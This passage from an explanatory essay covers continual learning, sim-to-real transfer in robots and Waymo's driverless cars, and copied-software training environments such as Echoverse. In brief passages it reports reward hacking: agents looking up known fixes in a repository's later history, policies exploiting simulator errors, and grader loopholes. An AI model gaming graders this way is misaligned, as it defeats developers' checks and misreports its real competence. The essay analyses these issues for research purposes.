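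The paper also splits an agent's error into *forgetting*, which is useful information the agent had and lost, and *implasticity*, which is useful information in a new observation that the agent failed to take in. An agent with frozen weights and no changing memory forgets nothing further, so all of its error is implasticity. An agent that keeps learning has less implasticity but risks forgetting. In a world that provides plenty of useful new information, the best agent will accept some forgetting, though a badly designed learner could forget more than it gains and do worse than a frozen one.

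Kumar and colleagues chose Rule 110 as an example of a suitable simulator. It is a row of cells that are each on or off, and a cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. The rule is a table with eight entries, which together form the number 110 in binary. Yet the row can carry out any computation that a computer can. The agent sees only part of the row and has to predict what it will see next. When the researchers trained networks of different depths to do this, the error fell with depth roughly in line with their first requirement.

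Even if the world has simple regularities, an agent that has learned them may still need to keep learning. In Rule 110, the regularities fit in a table of eight entries, which a network can easily store, but an agent that knew the table would still be surprised by what arrived from cells it could not see. The physical and social world may be similar. An agent can learn in training how booking sites generally work, but it cannot learn before release that a particular landlord changed the locks this morning. It has to observe such facts on the spot and store them somewhere.

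### An agent inside its own environment

Kumar and colleagues impose a limit on the agent's capacity. A later paper, which shares one author with theirs, derives the limit from the fact that every real agent is part of the world it acts in. The basic difficulty, described in *Embedded World-Models* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is that an agent modelling its environment in every detail would also have to model itself, and that self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

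*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) makes this idea mathematical. Its environment is a computation that can run any program, and each part of it changes only according to its neighbours. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells with a simple rule for updating them, is an example. The agent is a program that occupies a finite region of this environment. Some cells in the region are its inputs, others are its outputs, and the rest hold its internal state. Because the region is finite and the environment is not, there are always patterns of behaviour that the agent can't produce. Enlarging the agent changes which patterns these are but doesn't remove them all.

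The researchers then define a goal for such an agent, which they call *interactivity*:

interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

"Future" and "past" refer to the agent's own stream of inputs and outputs. K is the length of the shortest program that produces a given stream, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when given the past. An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because a very short program describes its future. An agent that acts on coin flips also scores close to zero, because its future is complicated but its past doesn't help predict it. A high score requires behaviour that is complicated and builds on what came before.

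Their first theorem shows that, apart from constants, the highest possible score for an agent with capacity C lies between αC and C, where α is a fraction below one. An agent of any size could therefore score higher if it were larger.

Nobody can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. The agent contains a predictor that keeps learning, and its score is the total squared error of a frozen copy of that predictor minus the total for the predictor itself. If the frozen copy's squared errors over three steps are 4, 5 and 6, and the learning predictor's are 4, 2 and 1, the agent scores 15 − 7 = 8. They prove in a second theorem that an agent maximising this score is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. If the predictor stops learning, it makes the same errors as its frozen copy and the score is zero. If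 the policy stops changing instead, the agent's actions become regular, and the predictor can learn them completely and then cannot improve further.

This proves that continued learning is necessary for a goal that rewards continued learning. It doesn't show the same for booking flats or winning at Go, because those tasks don't reward an agent for being newly predictable. However, the researchers speculate that an agent that can sustain a certain level of interactivity may be able to learn any behaviour that requires no more than that level, including behaviour that earns the most reward.

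In the experiments, a policy produced a list of 1,000 numbers at each step and observed only its own previous output, with no outside world. A simple predictor tried to learn the pattern, and the policy's task was to keep producing patterns that the predictor could learn but had not learned yet. A deep network with ReLU units, the ordinary nonlinear kind, produced outputs with no predictable structure, and its score collapsed. A deep linear network, which leaves out the nonlinear steps between layers, kept its score up by producing slowly shifting waves. Making it wider helped slightly, and making it deeper helped a lot.

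A linear network can't replace an ordinary one, because without nonlinear steps its layers amount to a single weighted sum, however many there are, so the result is more useful as a warning. The researchers think the nonlinear network lost some of its ability to learn, a known problem when training goes on for a long time. If so, the kind of network that current AI systems rely on is, in its standard form, poorly suited to continued learning, even where continued learning would be best.

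### Skills that nobody can rehearse

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for his podcast, bases his argument on current training methods rather than the size of the world. Most discussion of reinforcement learning focuses on whether a grader can check the result. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), Patel adds a second condition that he calls grindability, meaning that the developer must be able to run a task thousands of times in parallel from the same starting point.

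Patel's evidence is that AI has progressed more slowly at using ordinary software than at programming, even though it is easy to check whether an online order went through. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, but can't send a thousand agents through Amazon's checkout because Amazon would block them. Patel mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good visual training data and the large amount of memory that video takes up, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeatability. He also expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build accurate copies of common programs.

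He sees no such workaround for other skills. To practise building a business, winning a court case, trading profitably or helping a candidate win an election, an agent has to act in the real world, and the result may take months or years. Nobody can rerun the election with one speech changed to find out whether the speech mattered.

A method that learns only from results needs many cases to detect a small improvement. Suppose one way of arguing a type of lawsuit wins 50% of cases and another wins 55%. By the usual statistical standards, a firm would need about 1,600 cases with each approach to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A faithful simulator might run them in an afternoon, but a real firm may not see that many similar cases in decades, and the law would change in the meantime. Human lawyers manage with far fewer because they learn from more than the verdict, such as which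 argument made the judge impatient and which witness the jury disliked.

Much of a lawyer's work is repeatable, though. An agent can practise finding precedents, spotting contradictions in testimony and drafting motions, with quick feedback on each. Patel's argument then depends on whether practising these tasks makes an agent good at the whole job. He calls this an open empirical question but doubts that it does. One reason is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said models may do worse at long sessions if developers trained them on short ones. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks won't generalise to long ones either, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Amodei was explaining a technical problem with handling long inputs, so his remark is weak evidence about whether an agent can run a company.

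The shortage of repetitions also affects systems that keep learning after release. A deployed legal agent gets one outcome at a time, just as a firm does. Patel's example of a system that learns successfully in use is the Cursor code editor, whose suggestion model learns from over 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. This works because the situation is almost as repeatable as a simulator. Patel therefore ties continued learning to *sample efficiency*, the ability to learn much from little experience, so he is partly arguing for a kind of learner that developers don't yet have.

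Patel (2025) argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that if developers were close to a learner that works as people do, the whole approach of training on checkable outcomes would be "doomed", since such a learner would pick up Excel or a web browser at work. By 2026 he gave environments a larger role. He argued that they produce an agent competent enough to do real work, after which it can learn from its own experience instead.

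### Long sessions instead of new weights

Patel himself states the strongest reply to his argument. Today's models already adapt within a session, and they learn far more from each example there than in training. New employees often need six months to become useful. If a model could keep six months of work in its *context*, the text and other data it can take into account at once, it might learn the job without any change to its weights.

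Patel's first objection is that context takes too much memory. He calculates that Llama 3 70B, a model Meta released in 2024, stores 320 kilobytes for every token (a word or part of a word) in its context. It retains only about 0.075 bits per token of its training text, about 35 million times less. If an office job produced 50,000 tokens a day, storing 125 working days for one employee would take about two terabytes. Newer designs store much less per token, and Patel doesn't think network design is the main obstacle. His second objection is that compression is useful in itself. People become good at a job by keeping a few insights rather than recalling every day word for word, and he thinks forming those insights is part of what allows them to generalise.

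According to a comment under the LessWrong essay *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a model interpreting new evidence can choose only among explanations it is able to represent. If the true explanation is far outside that range, a longer context won't let the model represent it. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton says that creating a language model involved forming a great many new concepts through changes to the weights, and he sees no reason why this should happen only once.

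How serious this is depends on how new the situation is. A model working at an insurance company for six months will mostly encounter unfamiliar combinations of familiar things, such as forms, deadlines and colleagues with particular habits. A long context may well be enough to handle those. Founding a new branch of science would be a harder test, but few jobs require it.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about training language models, thinks Patel has identified the wrong bottleneck. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a reply to a 2025 post by Patel, he argues that continual learning in Patel's sense doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. He expects researchers to solve it eventually, but with a new type of AI rather than an improvement to systems based on language models. He thinks those systems can keep getting more powerful in the meantime, with memory and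 context supplying what they need to know about a user.

Lambert and Patel are partly answering different questions. Lambert asks whether AI will keep improving without continual learning, and the progress since his reply supports him. Patel asks whether such systems can replace a person who learns a job over months, and steady improvement on tasks that developers can train them on in advance doesn't show whether they can. Prominent developers have also disagreed. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, sided with Patel, while Amodei was more optimistic that a solution was near.

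### The claim that complex systems defeat all models

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that minds, languages and societies are complex systems whose parts and interactions keep changing and whose behaviour depends on their history and surroundings. A machine-learning model needs training data that is representative of the conditions in which it will be used, but a system that keeps changing in this way has no fixed distribution to draw such data from. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can model these systems well enough to build a machine with human-level intelligence. If they are right, a training environment with simulated people or markets can't prepare an agent for real ones, however large the environment is.

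It is largely true that training environments cannot fully capture the real world, but this alone does not show that learning must continue there. A model can be wrong about a complex system in the long run and still be useful for a particular purpose. Small errors in a weather model grow until the forecast is useless after a few weeks, yet tomorrow's forecast is good enough to plan a flight. Whether a model is good enough for an agent depends on how quickly its errors grow compared with how far ahead the agent has to look, and on how soon the agent can correct itself.

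Language offers a more direct test, because Landgrebe and Smith argued that machines would not master it. Languages change constantly, and every conversation depends on its context. Yet models trained on a large sample of past text now hold long conversations about subjects and documents that were not in the sample. The prediction has failed as a claim about performance, which is what matters for whether training prepares a system to act well. One can still deny that the models understand what they write.

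A narrower version of Landgrebe and Smith's argument still shows that developers can't guarantee how a trained system will behave in a changing society, because no sample of the past can put a limit on how often something really new will happen. That is a good reason to correct systems after release. Their full argument would rule out this remedy, because a model with updated weights is still a mathematical model fitted to past data.

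## How well robots and vehicles trained in simulation do in the real world

Robots and driverless cars are a good test of whether variety is enough, because a developer can run the same policy in a simulator and in reality and compare the scores. The performance that a policy trained in simulation loses when it controls a real machine is called the *sim-to-real gap*. A few dozen trials give a rough measure of how well a robot's policy works in reality, but the events that matter most for cars are so rare that measuring them takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

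### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube and then gave it a real one. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, describe a version of domain randomisation in which nobody has to choose the ranges by hand. *Automatic domain randomisation* widens them as the policy improves:

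1. Training starts in a single simulated environment, based on measurements of the real robot.
2. From time to time, the program sets one property to the edge of its current range, such as the strongest gravity allowed so far. It draws the other properties at random and records how well the policy does.
3. Once it has enough results for that edge, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, the program moves the edge outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the edge inwards.

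By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (it is 9.8 on Earth), and the cube's weight varied from 36 to 158 grams. The policy had been trained for the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

The researchers measured the effect of wider ranges on an easier task, turning a solid block to one requested position after another. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 positions in a row. The table gives the average number of positions reached.

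| Training | In simulation (500 trials) | On the real hand (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, equal training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

A developer who looked only at the simulated scores would have preferred the first policy, but the second did about five times as well on the real hand. The simulated test favoured the first policy because it used the same hand-chosen ranges that policy had trained on.

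On the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed a sequence of 15 quarter turns in six of ten trials and a sequence of 26, the most that any position of the cube requires, in two of ten. In these trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the system estimated the angles from camera images instead, it completed the shorter sequence twice and never completed the longer one. With only ten trials, two successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%.

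Randomisation mattered even more for the vision system. Without it, the network that estimated the cube's orientation was off by 4 degrees on simulated images and by 129 degrees on real ones. Randomisation raised the error on simulated images to 6.5 degrees but cut the error on real ones to 7.8 degrees.

The researchers also put a rubber glove on the hand, tied some of its fingers together, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy could still make several turns under each condition. It had not practised with any of them, but it had trained with random disturbances meant to stand in for effects missing from the simulator. This fits the argument that an agent can cope with an unforeseen cause if it has learned to correct the kind of effect that cause has, but the researchers did not count successes in these tests.

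Even a laboratory changes over time. When Akkaya and colleagues ran a block-turning policy from their earlier project on the robot again, its average fell from 18.8 positions to 4.0. They suspected that changes to the equipment and the simulation since the first test had caused the drop.

### Humanoids and arms in 2026

More recent robots learn in simulation to walk to an object and handle it. *Zero-HLM* (2026) trained a humanoid robot on 800 simulated demonstrations and no real ones. In real trials under varied conditions, such as new starting points and new object positions on the table, the robot succeeded 69 times out of 100, compared with 23 out of 100 after training on 100 real demonstrations. The simulated set was eight times as large, so the result doesn't show that one simulated demonstration is worth as much as a real one. But simulated demonstrations are much easier to produce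 in large numbers, and here a large, varied set of them prepared the robot better than a small set of real ones.

*FetchMan* (2026) describes another humanoid that trained entirely in simulation, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The real robot walked to an object and picked it up in 73.3% of attempts. One of the two design choices that decided whether the skill transferred was the encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into numbers. With a different encoder, success in simulation fell from 67% to 42%, but the real robot never completed the full task. The researchers think the better encoder captures the geometry of a scene, which differs less between simulation and reality than colours and textures do.

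The other choice was whether the policy's actions specified a change in position, such as bending the elbow two degrees further, or an absolute position, such as an elbow angle of 40 degrees. The version that used absolute positions also failed every full attempt on the real robot. More variety in the simulator might have made up for these design choices, but the experiment didn't test that.

Other tasks transfer much less well. In *AffordSim* (2026), researchers trained five policies only on simulated data and tested each on four tasks with a real robot arm, with ten trials per task. The best policy succeeded in 25% of its trials. It put a banana on a plate in four of ten trials, poured from a scoop into a bowl in three, and hung a mug on a rack in one. The tasks and policies had ranked similarly in simulation, so the researchers concluded that these tasks are difficult in themselves. A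 low success rate on a real robot therefore does not always indicate a large sim-to-real gap.

Contact between objects is particularly hard to simulate. While an arm moves through empty air, an error of a millimetre usually stays about a millimetre. When the arm hangs up a mug, the same error can make the handle hit the hook instead of sliding over it, which changes everything that follows. The forces also depend on details that simulators simplify, such as how surfaces bend and where they first touch. Akkaya and colleagues found that their virtual Rubik's cube jammed too easily when its pieces were perfect cubes, so they cut about 1.4 millimetres off the edges. They also corrected the simulated fingers, whose last two joints bent together, while on the real hand one bent before the other. This correction improved performance significantly, so even the best-known success of domain randomisation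 depended partly on making the simulator more accurate.

### Simulators learned from video

Some developers use a world model instead of writing down the rules of contact. A world model is a network trained on camera footage and a record of the robot's or car's action at each moment. It learns to predict the next frame from the frames so far and the next action. If a robot arm moved left in the recording, the correct prediction shows it further left, so the network has to learn the effects of actions.

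*GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes how a policy uses such a simulator. The policy receives a frame and chooses an action, the network generates the next frame, and the policy chooses its next action from that frame. The recordings limit what the network can learn because each one shows what happened after one action, not what would have happened after the others.

Errors build up because each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next. A cup that turns slightly blurred in one frame may have changed shape ten frames later. If the network had a 0.5% chance at each step of making a mistake that spoils the rest of the rollout, it would get through 200 steps without such a mistake only about 37% of the time. The network also trains mostly on real frames, so it has little training in continuing from its own flawed ones. *RoboWorld* (Jeon and Ye, 2026) reduces this mismatch by also training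 the network on frames it generated itself.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates 3D worlds that a person or an agent can move around in. SIMA 2, a DeepMind agent that follows instructions in video games, has practised in such worlds, with DeepMind's language model Gemini providing tasks and feedback. The agent improved, which supports the idea that agents can learn in generated worlds. The tests also took place in virtual worlds, so they don't measure how well this learning transfers to the physical world.

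The driverless-taxi company Waymo has adapted Genie 3 for driving. According to Waymo (2026), the model first learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, and further training taught it to produce the readings of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other drivers, or test what would have happened if the car had not given way. A simulator that only reconstructs a recorded drive breaks down when the car leaves the original route, because the recording lacks views from the new one, but Waymo's model can generate those views. It can also show events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

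Sutton complains that a generated world is small because its generator is small. Training the generator on general video partly answers this, because it learns far more about the real world than its builders could write down. However, a simulated elephant may look realistic without behaving realistically, since few videos show how an elephant reacts to an approaching driverless car.

### Whether a learned simulator ranks robots correctly

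Researchers check a learned simulator by running several policies both in it and on real robots and comparing the scores. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 when the two sets of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and about 0 when they are unrelated. Jeon and Ye report a correlation of 0.989 for their simulator, and 0.970 when only the order of the policies is compared. *OSCAR* (2026) compared seven policies over 65 sessions and also found a significant correlation with real results.

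*PolaRiS* (2025) tested Ctrl-World, an openly available video model, in more varied scenes and reported less favourable results. The model often hallucinated once the robot touched something, and it clearly misranked policies. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) found that their own model ranked policies in the right order and imitated arm movements well, but had trouble with realistic object interaction. Contact is thus a weak point of learned simulators as well as programmed ones.

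Programmed simulators can also fail to separate good policies from bad ones. The PolaRiS paper reports that nearly all the tested policies scored between 90% and 95% on Libero, a widely used simulated benchmark, although their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good.

Simulated scores can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 20% of real attempts, and in 95%, 85% and 75% of simulated ones. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet the worst policy's simulated success rate is almost four times its real one. Both learned simulators compared in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tended to err in this direction, making tasks easier than they were in reality. Such a simulator can help a developer choose between two policies, but not decide whether the better one is safe to release.

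Training policies in a simulator also demands more of it than ranking existing ones. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that agreement between simulated and real results depends on which policies the researchers tested, and that a new policy may reach unfamiliar states or exploit an error in the simulator. Training can turn such an error into reward hacking. For instance, if objects in the generated video stick to the gripper too readily, training can reinforce careless grasps. A correlation measured on existing policies can't rule this out for a policy later trained in the simulator.

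### How many miles it takes to rule out a rare event

Fatal crashes are so rare that a long drive without one proves little. Suppose a car's true rate is λ deaths per mile, and deaths occur independently of each other. The probability of driving n miles without one is then:

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

If deaths occur at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no deaths would have been less than 5%.

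People in the United States drive about 100 million miles for each death, and an often-used figure is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a company would need:

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

That number holds only if nobody dies. After one death the bound rises to about 4.74/n, and the company would need about 435 million miles. The calculation also assumes that the car and the roads stay the same, but companies change their software many times over such a distance.

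Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It still considers this too few for a statistical test of fatal crashes and doesn't report them separately. National figures are also a poor comparison, because Waymo's cars drive mainly in cities and crash rates vary considerably between places.

Its cars have also driven billions of miles in simulation. If none of those miles involved a death, the formula would give a very low upper bound on the death rate, but only for simulated driving. If a situation missing from the simulator causes one death per 100 million real miles, no amount of simulated driving would reveal it, because p(s) = 0 for that situation. Simulation is better suited to finding failures in situations that engineers can describe, and it can repeat those situations thousands of times with small changes.

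Less severe crashes happen often enough to compare. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 82% fewer with any reported injury, than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas. The 95% figure corresponds to about three crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. The most recent peer-reviewed paper that Waymo lists as a basis for its method, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections.

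Waymo's own researchers wrote that paper, but *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The institute counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers. It was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, though on a small sample. The institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

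This is strong evidence that a system prepared largely in simulation can drive safely in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't show that simulation alone is enough. Waymo has gathered real driving data since 2009, its engineers keep revising the software, and its cars can ask people for help. Nobody outside the company can tell how much worse the cars would drive without the simulated miles, or without the real ones.

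### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights failed across the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of the dark lights, and others stopped in the middle of intersections.

Waymo had prepared its cars for broken traffic lights. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they went through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it has interpreted the situation correctly. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, so some cars waited and added to the congestion.

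Suppose the remote staff can answer 20 requests for help a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, hardly any car waits long, but if 25 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute and reaches 150 after half an hour. Each car may behave exactly as it did in training, so testing one car at one dark intersection will not reveal the problem. To expose it, a simulator would have to include the whole fleet and the remote staff, and have many cars ask for help at once.

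Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Some of the stranded cars blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, such a blockage is hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent instead of as part of a fleet. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

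Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. After the December failure, Waymo began sending all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for firefighters and police.

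These changes prepare the cars for the next power cut, but not necessarily for other disasters. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wanted federal rules to guarantee backup for remote operations.

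In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, Waymo paused its service in the city again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo had published a simulated scene of a flooded street nine months earlier, so its simulator could generate a flood. That doesn't mean the cars had practised on enough floods, or that their training rewarded keeping the road clear for others.

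## How well practice in copied software and with simulated people carries over

Software should be easier to copy than the physical world. A booking site has no friction or weather, and a programmer with enough time could reproduce its behaviour exactly. But developers copy only part of each program and also have to find substitutes for the people who use it. For example, an agent that books lodging deals with landlords, and one that fixes bugs works for people who will have to maintain the code.

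### What copies cost and what they omit

Coding environments need the least imitation. The environment's developer takes a real code repository as it stood before someone fixed a bug, adds an operating system and tools, and grades with the project's own tests. The code is real, but the environment leaves out the people who discussed the bug and reviewed the fix. One founder told Barber and Denain that newer coding environments include more of an engineer's usual tools, such as an issue tracker and an editor.

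Websites and office programs take more work to copy because the developer usually has to write a substitute for code that runs on the owner's servers. Barber and Denain cite a price of about $20,000 for a copy of an ordinary website. One interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the office messaging program Slack. Each task usually adds $200 to $2,000. A $20,000 site with 200 tasks at $1,000 each therefore costs $220,000, and the site accounts for less than a tenth of the total. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that training then uses about $2,400 of computing per task. Saving $500 on a task is not worthwhile if a faulty grader wastes that computing.

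A researcher at one laboratory complained that people often have an AI build copies of websites that turn out too buggy to be useful. The interviewees' most consistent worry was reward hacking. In a code repository, for example, a model may look up the correct fix in the project's later history instead of working it out. One founder said it took a great many rounds of revision to make a grader robust against such tricks.

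### Repairing a copied application

In *Echoverse*, a Microsoft Research paper from July 2026, Pandya, Gupta and colleagues describe how they found and repaired faults in software of this kind. They built ten applications, including email, banking, health records and lodging, as well as two collections of small web pages for practising the use of date pickers and search filters. AI agents did most of the work under human supervision. Some agents wrote each application from a list of what its users must be able to do. Others tested it by operating its pages and reading its database, and a third group sorted the faults by cause and repaired them.

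A human tester would have missed some of the faults. On EchoStay, the lodging site, a person could easily set the number of guests, but agents often could not operate the control and left it at its default. Bookings for any other number then failed, even if the agent did everything else right. Repairing the control raised the share of affected bookings that agents could complete from 48% to 78%. On a copied forum, agents solved 36 of one group of 37 tasks, up from none, after the pages were repaired and loaded faster. In a chat application, the fault was in the grader, which no longer matched the data. Repairing it raised the share of tasks it could grade from 34% to 99%.

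A model trained on EchoStay before two rounds of repair scored 16.2%, and one trained on it afterwards scored 38.5%. The researchers tested each model on its own version of the site, with that version's tasks, so part of the rise may come from a fairer test rather than a better agent. Some repairs may also make the copy easier to use than real sites, which won't be changed to suit agents. If agents struggle with a guest control on EchoStay, they will probably struggle with similar controls on real sites.

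The Echoverse grader compares the application's database before and after each attempt, and a language model judges whether the difference includes the required change. The model is not given the agent's account of what it did, so a false claim of success does not help the agent pass. The grader also allows changes that the task did not require. This is sensible when an agent told to star an email also marks it as read. But under the same rule, an agent could book the right flat, cancel another trip, and still pass. REAL's grader requires the list of changes to match exactly, so it would fail the agent in both cases.

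Pandya and colleagues also tested whether training on simple copies of websites is better than no such training. They trained one model on simple copies of the recipe site Allrecipes and the AI site Hugging Face, with short, self-contained tasks, and another on deeper copies, where early choices affected later steps. They then tested both on the real sites. On Allrecipes, the starting model succeeded in 80% of tasks, the model trained on simple copies in 75%, and the model trained on deeper copies in 85%. On Hugging Face, the figures were 48%, 48% and 65%. The five-point loss on Allrecipes is about two tasks out of a few dozen, so it could easily be chance. The gain on Hugging Face, about six of 37 tasks, is somewhat better evidence that depth helps.

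For the main experiment, the researchers trained a model with 9 billion parameters on 21,009 successful attempts by GPT-5.4, a much larger model, across all twelve sets of software. They tested it in the copies and on two benchmarks that use live websites:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Copied software, average of 14 sets of tasks | 36.5% | 67.1% |
| WebVoyager, live sites | 66.5% | 71.5% |
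| Online-Mind2Web, live sites | 40.5% | 43.4% |

The agent gained about 31 points in the copies but only 5 and 3 points on live sites. The live runs used a service that gets around blocks on automated visitors; without it, scores were lower but rose by 5 and 8 points. The gap between the copies and the live sites doesn't cleanly measure how much the agent lost in moving to real software, because the two kinds of test cover different work. The copies train agents to change things while logged in, whereas the live benchmarks mostly involve finding information while logged out. No public benchmark can let an agent move money in strangers' bank accounts, so the work that makes these copies worth building has no comparable test on real sites.

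### More environments or more varied ones

Echoverse provides some evidence on whether variety matters more than repetition. When the researchers increased the number of training examples from 6,400 to 20,000 without adding applications, the score in the copied applications kept rising. On live sites, however, the WebVoyager score barely moved, from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. When they added applications instead, the WebVoyager score continued to improve and was highest with the full set.

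In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments on a larger scale. They generated 85 small programs for areas such as travel, finance and office work, each with a database and a set of tools that an agent can call. They then trained versions of the language model Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 50, 75 or all 85 environments. On the multi-turn part of BFCL, a benchmark for using software tools, each increase in the number of environments raised the scores of all three models. Training on all 85 raised the smallest model's score from 16.75% to 28.38%, the middle one's from 33.5% to 48.5%, and the largest one's from 41.25% to 49%.

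Xu and colleagues' experiment doesn't show where the returns from adding environments begin to fall. They infer diminishing returns because going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would be smaller even if every new environment helped equally.

Their comparison with other teams' models is a better reason not to rely on the number of environments. Averaged over four benchmarks, the middle-sized model scored 30.77 after training on the 85 environments, 29.56 after training on another team's 191, and 25.47 after training on a third team's 526. The largest model scored slightly lower after training on the 526 environments than before any of this training. The comparison shows that a collection six times as large can be less useful, but it can't isolate the effect of the environments'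 quality, because the teams also used different tasks and training methods.

One of the four benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, connects the agent to real online tools instead of copies, though the tasks are still benchmark tasks. The largest model's success rate on them rose from 5.15% to 13.75%, so it still failed most of them.

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the number of environments while keeping the total number of problems the same. One model practised on 20,000 problems of a single type, writing a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. Another practised on 5,000 of those and 5,000 each of three other types: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. Both started from Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters. The model with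 mixed practice did better on two mathematics benchmarks, although neither model had practised mathematics in this training. On a coding benchmark, it solved slightly fewer problems at the first attempt but more within ten attempts (*pass@10*).

By contrast, increasing the number of real coding problems from 25,000 to 81,000 had brought little improvement. Both results favour variety, at least for exam-like problems with exact answers. But the four types of exercise all involve short programs, and they differ much less than a bank's software differs from a hospital's. The researchers tested the model only on benchmarks, so the results don't show whether it would be more useful to a working programmer.

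An agent can also fail in a familiar environment because the software connecting it to that environment, called a *harness*, has changed. The harness gives the model its standing instructions, names the tools, formats what they return, controls how much of the session the model can still see, and may impose an order of work. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, created three versions of each of these five parts, giving 243 possible combinations. They trained on only 18, chosen so that any two versions of different parts appeared together exactly twice.

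The table gives scores on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office and file-handling tasks, for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The last column shows results with Claude Code, a commercial harness from Anthropic that none of the training used.

| Training | Original harness | 18 new combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harness | 59.82% | 48.12% | 46.02% |
| 18 harnesses | 59.63% | 58.60% | 49.62% |

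A developer who tested only with the original harness would have seen no benefit from training on a variety of harnesses. With new combinations, the model trained on one harness lost almost 12 points, while the one trained on 18 lost about one. OpenAI's robot hand had shown a similar pattern. The advantage of training on 18 harnesses was smaller with Claude Code, which differed from them in ways the researchers had not designed.

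In one case, narrow practice made a model worse. On a set of professional tasks with Claude Code, a smaller Qwen3 model scored 6.78% before reinforcement learning, 5.79% after training with one harness and 14.83% after training with 18. But using all 243 combinations within the same training budget gave worse results than using the selected 18. With more variants, the model gets less practice on each, and at some point too little. These tests also used benchmark tasks, although people use Claude Code for real work.

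### When the grader asks for the wrong thing

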